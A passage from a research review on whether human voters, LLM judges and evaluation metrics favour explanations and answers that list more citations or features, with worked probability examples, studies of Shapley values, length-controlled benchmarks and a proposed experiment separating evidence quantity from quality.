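The most informative disagreement is between the two analyses of SciArena. Zhao and colleagues found a slight preference for more citations, while Hou and colleagues found a preference for fewer. The votes they analysed almost certainly overlap. Ai2, the research institute that runs the site, reports over 13,000 votes from the first four months, and the total has since passed 20,000. The voters had similar expertise and the same access to the sources, so neither expertise nor access easily explains the opposite results.

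The analyses differ more. Hou and colleagues compared answers with similar variety, length and content, while Zhao and colleagues' simpler analysis did not separate the effect of citations from the effects of things that usually accompany them. The results for length changed in the same way. Zhao and colleagues found that longer answers did better, but Hou and colleagues found that length made no reliable difference, while unique content raised the chance of winning by 4.2 percentage points. Comparing similar answers only partly solves the problem, because researchers can adjust only for the properties they measure.

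Hou and colleagues' result adjusts for variety, and when two answers have equally varied sources, the one with more citations will often be citing the same papers again. The result may therefore reflect a dislike of repetition. It doesn't show that people would prefer three sources to six, because adding a new source usually increases both variety and number, which have opposite effects.

Search Arena didn't separate new sources from repeated ones, so its voters may have been rewarding variety. That could reconcile the direction of its result with SciArena's, but the effect of variety in SciArena is too small to account for Search Arena's result by itself. One standard deviation of variety adds 1.8 points in SciArena, while one unit of the citation measure in Search Arena adds about five. This comparison is rough because the two units may not be equivalent.

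Expertise is a more plausible reason for the gap between the two sites, because both sets of researchers used the same kind of analysis. A scientist who sees an author and year may recognise the paper and know it doesn't support the claim. That would explain why irrelevant citations hurt answers in SciArena but not in Search Arena. Another difference is that both models in SciArena worked from the same passages, so extra citations couldn't be a sign of a better search. In Search Arena they could be, so voters may have been right to prefer answers with more citations.

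Non-experts also don't always reward extra citations. In Ding and colleagues' study, members of the public trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Search Arena's voters had asked the questions themselves, so it isn't clear that they judged answers by the number of citations because they had little at stake.

People could look at the sources in all three studies, so access to them explains less than it might seem to. The important thing is whether people looked. If Search Arena's voters checked sources as rarely as Ding and colleagues' participants, most of them couldn't have known which citations were irrelevant. But a preference for fewer citations doesn't require reading the sources. Skywork had the strongest such preference, and it had no access to them.

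The remaining difference is that Search Arena's users chose between two answers shown side by side, so they could notice that one had more citations. Ding and colleagues' participants rated answers, and each saw only one number of citations throughout the experiment. Someone who always sees five citations has nothing to compare them with and may notice only that the answer has sources. The number of citations could therefore affect votes without affecting ratings. A person can also trust two answers equally and still prefer the one with more links to follow up. This explanation is untested, because none of these studies had people both rate the same answers separately and choose between them.

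## When is it a mistake to prefer more evidence?

Someone who prefers an answer with five citations to an answer with one may have been swayed by the number, or may have good reason to think that five sources support the answer better. The preference is a mistake only if the extra citations add less support than the person thinks. Probability theory can be used to calculate how much they add.

### How much an item should count

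A piece of evidence supports a conclusion if it is more likely to appear when the conclusion is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | conclusion true) / P(evidence | conclusion false)

*Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence* (Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado, 2024) uses the example of two doctors who examine a patient for a tumour. The junior doctor is right four times out of five, so their report of a tumour has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, meaning the report is four times as likely if the patient has a tumour as if they don't. The senior doctor is right 19 times out of 20, so the ratio for their report is 0.95/0.05 = 19. Evidence with a ratio of 1 has no bearing on the conclusion, and evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it.

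Multiplying the odds by the ratio updates a belief. If one patient in ten has a tumour, the odds start at 1 to 9. The junior doctor's report raises them to 4 to 9, or 31 per cent. If the senior doctor independently agrees, they rise to 76 to 9, or 89 per cent.

The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the weights of independent items add up. Items are independent if, once we know whether the conclusion is true, seeing one doesn't change the probability of seeing another. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, give the example of a fever that doubles the odds of flu, which has a weight of log 2. Three independent symptoms like this would have a total weight of 3 log 2, which multiplies the odds by eight.

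| Evidence, starting from even odds | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One item that doubles the odds | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Three independent items that each double the odds | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| One item that doubles the odds, stated three times | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Six independent items with a ratio of 1.1 each | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| One item with a ratio of 5 | 5 to 1 | 83% |

A reader should find three independent symptoms more convincing than one, but six very weak pieces of evidence less convincing than one strong piece.

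### Items that repeat one another

When items overlap, each should count only for what it adds to the earlier ones. The ratio for a second item is then

P(second item | first item, conclusion true) / P(second item | first item, conclusion false)

Restating an item we already have adds nothing new, so the restatement has a ratio of 1 and a weight of zero. Partial overlap is more common. Suppose a bank lists missed payments and a low credit score as reasons to refuse a loan. The missed payments may have lowered the score, in which case the score adds less than it would alone. Items can also add more together than they would separately. For example, the facts about Ghanzi and the Kalahari are useful only together.

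People don't reliably allow for overlap. Strittmatter and colleagues gave 80 people two agreeing reports about a patient or a criminal suspect. Sometimes the second investigator had read the first report. Participants recognised this dependence when asked about it, but on average it didn't change how probable they thought the conclusion was. This may not have been a mistake. The researchers also asked how likely the second investigator was to agree with a correct or incorrect first report, and used each participant's answers to calculate how probable that participant should have thought the conclusion was. Whether the second investigator had read the first report made no reliable difference to these calculated probabilities either, so participants may have expected reading it to have very little influence.

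Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, found that people were as confident in a claim when several reports relied on the same source as when they relied on independent ones. This effect seems to weaken with more repetition. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, showed 132 people social media posts in which experts supported genetically modified crops. The first few supporting posts raised confidence by similar amounts whether they cited one expert or several. As the total approached ten, confidence kept rising only among people who saw different experts. A second experiment with 146 people and posts opposing the crops had similar results.

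These readers could see that the same name kept appearing. Someone reading a list of four or five features has fewer items to compare and often no sign that any overlap, so duplicates may be harder to notice.

### Items chosen to persuade

Even independent items can mislead if someone has selected them. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 414 students. An urn was equally likely to be red or yellow. The letter A was on 45 per cent of the balls in a red urn and 10 per cent in a yellow one. One student, the sender, saw the urn's colour and a random sample of its balls, and could show the receiver, another student, at most one or at most three of the sampled balls. The receiver guessed the probability that the urn was red, and the sender earned more for higher guesses.

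If senders always show their best balls, the contents of the urns determine how much an A should count. Each cell gives the likelihood ratio, followed by the probability that the urn is red.

| Balls in the sample | Receiver sees one A (limit of one) | Receiver sees three As (limit of three) |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the sender may show | 4.5 (82%) | 91 (99%) |
| 10 | 1.5 (60%) | 12.8 (93%) |
| 50 | 1.005 (50%) | 1.13 (53%) |

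Three As picked from a sample of 50 balls are much weaker evidence than one A from a sample of one, because 50 balls from even the yellow urn will usually include at least three As. The number of favourable items therefore means little unless the reader knows how many items the explainer had to choose from.

Receivers only partly understood this. When they saw a single A, their average guess was 82 per cent if it was the only ball in the sample and 64 per cent if the sample had 50. Some senders were reluctant to mislead, so an A from a large sample was more informative than the table implies. Even so, when receivers saw one ball from a sample of 50, their guesses were about 10 percentage points too high on average, given how senders behaved.

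The receivers also knew the size of the sample, whereas a loan applicant who sees three reasons for a refusal may not know whether the model used five features or 500, or how many of them counted in the applicant's favour. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) shows mathematically that when readers can't tell how much evidence a sender has or what the sender left out, a nearly optimal strategy is to exaggerate the claim and provide as much supporting evidence as readers would expect if it were true. An explanation method that shows only the features that most supported the output can have a similar effect, even if nobody intends to persuade.

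### Is the conclusion right, and why did the model reach it?

The calculations so far have been about whether a conclusion is true. A reader may instead want to know why a model reached it, and an extra piece of evidence that helps with one question can hurt with the other.

| What the longer list adds | The case that the applicant is a risk | The account of the model's decision |
|---|---|---|
| A separate sign of risk that the model used | Stronger | More complete |
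| A real sign of risk that the model ignored | Stronger | Less accurate |
| A feature that the model used but that has no bearing on risk | No stronger | More complete |
| A restatement of an earlier item | No stronger | No more complete |
| An invented feature | No stronger | Less accurate |

Researchers who design feature lists disagree about items of the second kind. Many lists use Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its features. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the expected output when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, argue that a feature the model doesn't use should get a score of zero. Some versions of the method give such features a nonzero score.

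Suppose a model predicts health risk from waist size alone. One person's waist size and body mass index (BMI) are both one standard deviation above average, and the two measurements have a correlation of 0.8. The model's prediction for this person is one point above average. "Interventional" Shapley values ignore the correlation and give waist size the whole point. "Observational" Shapley values take it into account. If BMI is considered before waist size, it raises the expected prediction by 0.8 points, because people with a high BMI tend to have larger waists. If BMI is considered after waist size, it adds nothing. Averaging the two gives BMI 0.4 points and leaves 0.6 for waist size. The observational explanation therefore lists two items, although the model used only one.

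In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same difference in a real model. They trained it on data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The interventional version gave BMI no credit, while the observational version gave it some.

They argue that each version suits a different purpose. In a test on loan applications, they replaced each applicant's highest-scoring features with average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they used the interventional scores to choose the features, so those scores would be more useful to an applicant who wants a different decision. In a second test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational scores identified more of the 40, because they also highlighted genes that the model had not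 used but that were correlated with genes it had. A researcher looking for causes in the world can therefore have good reason to want an explanation that includes features the model did not use.

Shapley values can also give a score of zero to the feature that decided an output. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two features, each either 0 or 1. If the first feature is 1, the output is 1. Otherwise, the output is 1.5 when the second feature is 1 and −0.5 when it is 0. When both features are 1, the first alone guarantees the output. But revealing the first feature raises the expected output by 0.25 if the second is still unknown and lowers it by 0.25 if the second is already known. The Shapley value averages these two changes, so the first feature scores zero. The second feature scores 0.25, even though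 changing it would not have changed this output.

The example is artificial, but unused features can also turn up in explanations of trained networks. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) reports an experiment with SHAP, a popular tool for estimating Shapley values. On average, 47 per cent of the input features that SHAP marked as relevant had no active connection to the network's hidden layer. The figure comes from one type of network and depends on the score at which the researchers counted a feature as relevant.

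A good measure of faithfulness should therefore penalise lists that include everything. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes such a measure for language models. The researchers insert something into the input, then check whether it changes the model's decision and whether the model's explanation mentions it. They reward the model for mentioning an insertion that changed the decision or omitting one that didn't, so it misses the reward if it mentions an insertion that made no difference.

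### Explanations that show the weights

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues propose a display that shows a positive or negative weight beside each feature, along with the total weight and the odds before any evidence is considered. A reader can then see that six weak reasons amount to little, or that unfavourable features nearly cancel the favourable ones. If there are many possible outputs, the method rules them out in stages. For example, it might first explain why a model predicted a viral disease rather than a bacterial one, then why it predicted flu rather than another viral disease.

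The researchers recommend including only the most relevant facts. When there are many features, a designer can group related ones or hide those with small weights. They mention a cut-off weight of 2, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 7.4 if the weights are natural logarithms. This would hide all six weak items in the earlier example, but it would also hide 30 independent items, each with a ratio of 1.1, that together raise even odds to 17 to 1. A designer who hides small items should therefore still include them in the total.

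Ten machine-learning practitioners tried the display with a model that sorted news articles into six categories. They could generally use it, although seven struggled with the starting probabilities and two gave wrong answers after misreading negative weights. They had no strong preference between individual features and groups. The study was too small for statistical comparisons, and it didn't test whether seeing the weights reduces people's preference for longer lists.

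The weights can also be wrong. When the method can't estimate how features overlap, it can treat them as independent and count duplicates in full. It also measures which features tend to accompany an output, so it can give weight to a feature that the model never used. In the waist-size example, BMI would get some weight if it came before waist size and none if it came after.

*Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) uses the same mathematics to test explanation methods that are partly random. The researchers run a method many times on one input and count how often it selects the same features. Before the runs, they assign a probability of 1/2 to the claim that one particular feature matters, and 1/16 to the claim that four particular features all matter. The longer list starts with a lower probability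 because a conjunction can't be more probable than any of its parts. But repeated runs test only consistency, so a method that always selected the same wrong features would do very well. Testing accuracy requires comparing the results with a list from another source.

### When number is a fair cue

People often can't estimate likelihood ratios or check what a model used, so the number of supporting items may be the best guide they have. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found that people used an explanation's simplicity as a cue to how probable it was, and relied on simplicity more when they had to estimate the relevant probabilities themselves than when the researchers supplied them. People could use the number of supporting items in the same way, though the experiments didn't test this.

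There are at least three arguments for trusting the number:

- **Completeness.** When an explainer chooses from a fixed set of evidence, showing more of it leaves less room for selection. With ten balls in the sample, raising Farina and colleagues' limit from one to three increased the correlation between receivers' guesses and the truth from 0.26 to 0.62. With 50 balls, it brought no improvement.
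- **Robustness.** One item with a ratio of 8 supports a conclusion as strongly as three independent items with a ratio of 2. But if one item turns out to be false, the single-item case collapses, while the other still has odds of 4 to 1. This doesn't apply to the conditions in a rule, which must all hold.
- **Effort.** A person who gives ten good reasons has probably thought about the question. The number says less about effort when software wrote the list, because a program can print ten features as easily as two.

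These arguments hold only if longer explanations tend to be better in the setting where people meet them. Explanations people can't check may still be informative. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), language models' explanations of their own outputs helped other models predict their behaviour, and the best corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. However, changing how a model writes its explanations can make them more appealing without making them more accurate. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), one style of prompt brought models' explanations closer to human reasoning but made them less faithful. Neither study varied the number of reasons, but a developer who rewards long lists could weaken the link between number and quality in the same way.

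### What would show an error

A person can follow a sensible cue and still choose the worse explanation. If an explanation lists an invented feature and no reader could tell it was invented, someone who prefers that explanation has chosen wrongly but hasn't necessarily reasoned badly. The same may be true of the Search Arena voters who rewarded irrelevant citations.

There is stronger evidence of a mistake when people ignore relevant information they already have. Someone who knows that two items restate the same fact, but gives them as much credit as two independent items, is counting that fact twice. Someone who gives full credit to a feature after learning that it is irrelevant or invented is also making a mistake. Overlapping items may still deserve some credit, but only for what they add.

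Whether it is a mistake to favour more evidence also depends on what the researchers asked. Suppose people know that a bank's model ignored an applicant's unstable income. They shouldn't favour a list of reasons for including unstable income if they were asked which list better explains the model's decision, but they could be right to favour it if they were asked which list makes the better case against the loan.

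## How can the amount of evidence distort a ranking of explanation methods?

A benchmark adds up many individual choices, so even a slight preference for longer explanations can change which method comes first. A simple model of a vote, similar to the one behind the Search Arena results, makes it possible to calculate when this happens:

log(P / (1 − P)) = (q_A − q_B) + β(n_A − n_B)

Here *P* is the probability that a voter chooses method A's explanation over method B's, and the left side is the log-odds of that choice. Each method has a quality, *q*, and shows *n* supporting items. Each extra item adds β to the log-odds.

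Suppose method A lists ten features, method B lists five, and β has an illustrative value of 0.058, so A's five extra features add 0.29 to the log-odds that people prefer A. If the methods are equally good, A wins 1 / (1 + e^−0.29), or 57 per cent, of the votes. If A is worse by 0.2, the log-odds fall to 0.09, but A still wins 52 per cent. Without the quantity effect, B would have won that comparison with 55 per cent, so the extra features reverse the ranking.

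A comes first whenever its advantage in quantity is larger than its deficit in quality. The risk of a wrong ranking is therefore greatest when the methods are close in quality. If A were worse by 1 instead of 0.2, its extra evidence would raise its share of the votes from 27 to 33 per cent, and B would still come first.

Collecting more votes doesn't solve the problem. With 500 votes, a result of 52 per cent could easily arise by chance. With about 1,900, the 95 per cent interval would typically exclude 50 per cent, and the benchmark would show a statistically significant advantage for the worse method.

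In the model, every item counts equally for every voter, which is too simple. Fürnkranz and colleagues found a preference for longer rules about mushrooms and cities but not about traffic or films, so the same two methods could swap ranks if a benchmark's subjects changed. Voters may also dislike extra items, as Hou and colleagues found for citations in SciArena. In that case β is negative, and the better of two methods can lose because it shows more items.

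### The number of items as a setting

Explanation methods are especially prone to this problem because many of them score every feature of the input and leave someone else to decide how many to show. The table uses the same two methods, with A worse by 0.2, and assumes that changing the number of features doesn't affect either method's quality.

| Features A shows | Features B shows | A's win rate |
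|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 5 | 52% |
| 5 | 10 | 38% |

An experimenter could thus decide the winner with a setting that has nothing to do with how either method finds its features.

Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, present CLUE, a system that explains why a fact-checking model is uncertain about a claim. CLUE looks for pairs of passages that agree or conflict and gives the highest-scoring pairs to a language model, which writes the explanation. The researchers used three pairs to keep the explanations from becoming too long, and they suggest that later studies vary the number.

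The evidence a reader sees can vary even when the setting is fixed. With the language model that followed the instructions best, CLUE's explanations mentioned between 20 and 44 per cent of the pairs CLUE had supplied, depending on the version and the dataset. They also included pairs it had not supplied.

Some explanation methods can't be matched for quantity because their outputs have no common unit. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 methods for explaining how a model classified an image. Fourteen produce heatmaps, which colour the important parts of the image, and six produce scores for concepts such as "wheel" or "headlight". People generally rated the heatmaps higher. A concept list has a definite number of entries but a heatmap doesn't, so this comparison can't show whether quantity affected the ratings.

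### What evaluations ask people to judge

Sometimes the rating question itself favours longer explanations. In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to judge free-text rationales for answers to 230 common-sense questions. They first said whether the rationale justified the answer. If it did, they rated how much additional information it supplied, from "none" (0) to "enough" (3). A rationale that did not justify the answer scored −1.

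The researchers wanted to catch rationales that only repeat the question and answer. One of their examples asks where personal mushrooms can be kept fresh, and the empty rationale is that personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. Their automated measure, also called REV, compares how predictable the answer is from such a restatement alone and from the restatement together with the rationale:

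REV = log P(answer | rationale, restatement) − log P(answer | restatement)

REV takes its probabilities from two trained language models. A rationale that adds no information scores about zero, however long it is, so REV doesn't reward length itself. But adding another relevant fact can raise both the REV score and the human score, and neither penalizes a rationale for giving readers more than they need.

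Chen and colleagues also reused ratings of 250 rationales written by GPT-3, an early large language model. The original raters rated the amount of information as "not enough", "enough" or "too much", which Chen and colleagues converted to 0, 1 and 2. These numbers are reasonable as a scale of amount, but it would be a mistake to read them as a scale of quality, because "too much" gets the highest number and the researchers who collected the ratings preferred "enough".

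*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) similarly asked raters how much new information a rationale gave beyond restating the question and the answer, again on a scale from −1 to 3. Rationales from GPT-4 averaged 2.69, those from GPT-3.5 2.32, and those from two smaller models 1.16 and 0.39. If GPT-4's rationales contained more facts, that would be a legitimate reason for its lead in perceived informativeness, but it wouldn't show that each fact was better or that readers wanted them all.

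Jiang and colleagues were also concerned that automated measures score a rationale higher for revealing the answer. When they added a sentence such as "The answer is True" to rationales written by people, the average REV score rose from −0.04 to 0.15, though the sentence explains nothing. The score from their own measure, RORA, rose only from 0.115 to 0.119. RORA detects words that reveal the answer, creates versions of the rationale in which those words point to a different answer, and trains the scoring model to ignore those words.

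RORA therefore resists one kind of worthless addition. Neither measure checks whether a rationale is true, as both teams acknowledge, so an invented fact that supports the answer could still raise the score.

Sun and colleagues had twelve participants rank three explanations for each of 40 claims on coverage and non-redundancy. Coverage meant that an explanation included all the important information, and non-redundancy meant that it contained nothing irrelevant or repetitive. Adding filler should hurt an explanation on non-redundancy, while adding a new and relevant point should help it on coverage without hurting it on non-redundancy. Together, the criteria still favour explanations with more distinct points.

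One of CLUE's two versions came first in 72 per cent of the rankings for coverage and 76 per cent for non-redundancy, so padding is unlikely to explain its results. But these percentages are weaker evidence that people preferred CLUE than they seem, because two of the three explanations came from CLUE, and one of them would have come first about 67 per cent of the time if participants had ranked them at random. In the rankings for overall quality, a CLUE version came first 68 per cent of the time.

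In one of the two versions of CLUE, the researchers steered the language model's attention towards the supplied pairs. This version kept closer to those pairs and did better on an automated test of faithfulness, but participants ranked the other version slightly higher for overall quality. The researchers suggest that the steered text was sometimes less natural, because some of the supplied pairs were fragments, and that the other version may have included extra points that participants considered important. If those points did raise its ranking, participants were rewarding material that the method hadn't identified as a main source of the model's uncertainty. Sun's 2026 thesis reprints the study.

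Kazmierczak and colleagues asked their 24 raters whether an explanation was consistent with how they would explain the predicted class themselves. This question measures agreement with the rater's expectations, so if a model recognises dogs by the grass around them, a heatmap that correctly highlights the grass should get a low rating.

The ratings were only weakly correlated with faithfulness, with correlations from −0.05 to 0.11 between the first four rating questions and four versions of an automated faithfulness test. Agreement with expectations had a correlation of −0.14 with sparseness, a measure of how far a heatmap concentrates importance in a small area. Heatmaps that spread importance more widely therefore tended to match raters' expectations slightly better, but sparseness accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in those ratings. A larger coloured area is also only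 loosely comparable to a longer list of reasons.

### Two facts or forty-one

Extra evidence can affect people's ratings and automated scores very differently. Schuff and colleagues studied question-answering systems from a public leaderboard, which ranks systems by how closely their answers and supporting facts match those chosen by people. The score, joint F1, falls if a system leaves out a chosen fact or adds one that wasn't chosen.

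Two of the artificial systems provide an extreme test. Both always gave the right answer, but one showed only the facts chosen by people, while the other showed every sentence in the source material.

| | Chosen facts only | All available facts |
|---|---|---|
| Facts per answer | 2.4 | 41 |
| Words per answer | 58 | 924 |
| Leaderboard score (0 to 1) | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 83.3 | 85.8 |
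| Helps me decide if the answer is correct (1 to 7) | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Helps me understand how the model reached it (1 to 7) | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Seconds per question | 41 | 75 |

The system that showed everything would come far behind on the leaderboard. People found it somewhat less helpful but about as usable. Only five people rated each system, so the small difference in usability could easily be due to chance, and even the larger differences are uncertain.

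The times suggest that people didn't read most of the longer explanations. Reading 924 words at a typical speed of about 240 words a minute takes almost four minutes, but participants spent an average of 75 seconds on each question, including answering it. They may have searched for the relevant sentences and ignored the rest. Their ratings therefore reflect how people respond to having a lot of evidence available, much more than what they think of 41 facts they have read.

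Automated scores and human ratings also disagreed about the real systems. Seven of the ten scored higher for usability than the human-chosen facts, which the leaderboard treats as perfect. One system, S2G-large, ranked third of the ten for usability but last on a measure of how well the answer and the displayed facts fit together. Most correlations between automated scores and human ratings were below 0.5.

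Schuff and colleagues conclude that no single score captures the quality of an explanation, and they don't treat people's ratings as decisive either. They cite a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people rated one decision-support system as more helpful and trustworthy but performed significantly better with the other, so ranking the systems by those ratings would have put the less useful one first.

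### Replacing the voters with a model

An LLM judge can have its own quantity effect, with a different β from people's, even though it doesn't get tired or skip the end of a list. It can also make the ranking worse, because a single judge applies the same preference to every comparison, while the preferences of many different voters may partly cancel out.

In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran an early test for such preferences. They had 16 language models answer 50 questions and then judge one another's answers in pairs. To measure length bias, they counted how often each judge chose the longer answer, assuming that an unbiased judge would do so half the time. This holds only if longer answers are no better on average. If they contain more correct information, a good judge should choose them more often, and the test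 would count this as bias.

Koo and colleagues examined six biases and found signs of bias in about 40 per cent of comparisons. The model judges' rankings matched people's rankings poorly, with an average agreement of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judges were models from 2023 or early 2024, so their failures are weak evidence about current models.

Three of the four newer judges that Hou and colleagues tested still favoured longer answers. People had no reliable preference for length, so these judges added a bias instead of copying a human one. Their preference of about 10 percentage points adds about 0.4 to the log-odds when the odds start even. That is twice the quality deficit of 0.2 in the earlier example, so it would be more than enough to hide it.

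If people prefer explanations that list more items, a judge trained to agree with them can learn the same preference, because a judge that ignores the number of items will agree with them less often. A high rate of agreement therefore can't show that a judge is free of the bias.

### Training on the votes

A biased ranking only affects the choice among explanations that existing methods produce. Developers can also use votes to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an output, and then train a system to maximize its score from that model. The system can then learn to produce whatever the reward model overvalues.

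Suppose an explanation is best with five items, and its quality falls by 0.01 times the square of the distance from five. With eight items, it loses 0.09. If β is still 0.058, the three extra items add 0.174, so the longer explanation beats the better one in 52 per cent of votes. Training would push the system towards eight items, although five would serve readers better, and a larger β would push it further.

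Kazmierczak and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with images. They trained a model to predict their human ratings. In one test, they used it to pick the existing explanation with the highest predicted rating for each image. The chosen explanations were about as faithful as the average one, with scores of 0.063 and 0.058 respectively.

They then used the predicted ratings to change the explanations themselves. A method called RISE hides random parts of an image and uses the model's confidence to decide how much each pattern of hidden parts should count. The researchers mixed in the predicted human rating:

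weight = λ × predicted rating + (1 − λ) × model's confidence

The heatmaps seemed slightly more precise when the predicted rating was given some weight. When λ was 1, so that only the predicted rating counted, the heatmaps began to highlight regions that had no basis in the model's behaviour and to leave out others. The researchers also noticed that the predicted ratings were higher for large heatmaps, although the human raters had only slightly preferred spread-out heatmaps.

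Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing what happens when a system learns from biased ratings, but the evidence is limited. The researchers based these conclusions on examples they looked at, and didn't measure how much the heatmaps grew. The rating model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.5 with the most common human rating, compared with 0.84 for an individual rater, so some of the preference for large heatmaps may have come from the model's errors. The experiment also didn't involve a language model, which could add reasons to a list much more freely than RISE can enlarge a heatmap.

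Schuff and colleagues found a related pattern on their leaderboard, where developers competed for a high joint F1 instead of votes. Higher scores tended to go with better human ratings among earlier systems, but the correlations weakened among later ones, and some became negative. We would expect this if developers had learned to raise the score in ways that didn't help readers, but with only ten real systems spread over several years, a few unusual entries could have produced the same decline.

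## How can a study separate the amount of evidence from its quality?

A study can most simply stop quantity from deciding a comparison by making every explanation method show the same number of items. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, did this with two methods that score each word of a passage by its influence on a model's answer. Participants saw the ten highest-scoring words for the start of the answer and the ten for its end. The two sets often overlapped, so the total number of words shown could still vary slightly.

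Matching explanations by length takes little effort, but it can disadvantage methods that naturally produce longer or shorter ones. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, give the example of a film review that a model classed as positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." Anchor, a method that searches for a short rule that almost guarantees the output, returned the single word "bittersweet". LIME, which estimates a weight for each feature, returned five words because the researchers had set it to show five. Cutting LIME's list to one word would discard most of its output, while extending Anchor's rule to five would add conditions that its algorithm had left out as unnecessary.

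Researchers can help separate the amount of evidence from its quality by comparing methods at several lengths. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for rationales, includes a test that uses the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words in turn. If one method scores best at every length, its lead doesn't come from showing more evidence.

In some settings, the right number of items differs from case to case. Lenders in the United States who refuse credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) analyses a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that names a fixed number of reasons, those that contributed most to the refusal. But the official interpretation of the rules forbids lenders to leave out any principal reason. A study that limited every method to two reasons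 would penalise any method that had correctly found a third.

Matching also can't show whether people prefer longer lists, since it removes the difference that would reveal the preference.

### Adjusting the votes

Researchers who already have votes can adjust for quantity afterwards. They add the differences in item count and length to the statistical model of the votes, estimate their effects, and calculate how often each method would have won if those differences had been zero.

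Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, adjusted scores for the length of chatbot answers to separate length from quality. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, a version of GPT-4. When the researchers asked the baseline model to be concise, it won 22.9 per cent of comparisons with its own standard answers. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it won 64.3 per cent. After the adjustment for length, these figures were 41.9 and 51.6 per cent.

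The adjusted ranking also correlated better with human votes on the website Chatbot Arena (0.98 instead of 0.94). This is weak evidence that the adjustment isolates quality, because the voters may like long answers too.

The main risk in adjusting for the number of items is over-correction. Suppose method A lists ten features that a model really used, while method B lists only five of them. Each extra feature adds 0.058 to the log-odds of a vote for A, of which 0.04 is due to the fuller account and 0.018 to quantity alone. A study can estimate only the sum of the two from the votes, so adjusting for item count would remove A's whole advantage of 0.29, including the 0.20 due to its fuller account.

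Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable way to win votes, which is reasonable for padding but not for extra facts that readers need. *RSI Arena* adjusts its ratings for length, headings, bold text and the number of list items, as Arena's main leaderboard has done by default since May 2025. If each list item gives a separate reason, the adjustment treats additional reasons as style. *RSI Arena* also reports the unadjusted ratings, so readers can see how much difference the adjustment makes.

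Adjusting for quantity also requires the number of items to vary within each method. If A always lists ten features and B always lists five, we can't calculate whether people prefer A because of which features it lists or because it lists ten. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this problem for AlpacaEval and suggests prompting models for both shorter and longer answers. Item count and word count are hard to separate for the same reason.

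Even a careful adjustment doesn't remove every influence on a score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the requested length made one model's adjusted win rate vary between 23 and 29 per cent. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which analyses a French voting site, warns against treating an adjusted score as a measure of skill alone, because it also reflects every preference that the researchers didn't measure.

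### An experiment with feature lists

A factorial experiment varies the amount of evidence and its quality independently, and assigns the versions at random. It can measure the effect of quantity directly, but the researchers have to write the explanations themselves, so the results may not apply to explanations produced by real methods.

Suppose a lender scores applications by adding and subtracting points. A refused applicant lost 40 points for each of three features, 20 for each of six others and 10 for each of another six. The applicant lost no points for several other features. Because the points add up, the researchers know exactly what each feature contributed to the refusal.

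Participants see two lists for the same refusal, in random order, and choose the one that better explains the lender's decision. Each participant makes the seven comparisons in the table three times, with a new applicant each time.

| First list | Second list | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Three features at 40 points each | Six features at 20 points each | Number, with the total fixed at 120 |
| Three features at 20 points each | Six features at 10 points each | Number, with the total fixed at 60 |
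| Three features at 40 points each | Three features at 20 points each | Quality, with the number fixed |
| Six features at 20 points each | Six features at 10 points each | Quality, with the number fixed |
| Three features at 40 points each | The same three, each also stated in other words | Duplicated items |
| Three features at 40 points each | The same three and three that cost no points | Irrelevant items |
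| Three features at 40 points each | The same three and three that aren't in the application | Invented items |

The lists show the points in the first four comparisons but not in the last three. In the last three, half of the participants can consult the application and the lender's full scoring table, while the rest see only the lists. Choosing a list with invented features is clearly a mistake only for participants who can check it against those documents.

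The researchers also need to keep a single striking feature from deciding the choice. They should first have a separate group rate how serious each feature sounds, then use the ratings to make the most serious feature in each list equally serious in the first two comparisons. They also need to pad half of the three-feature lists with plain descriptions until they have as many words as the six-feature lists.

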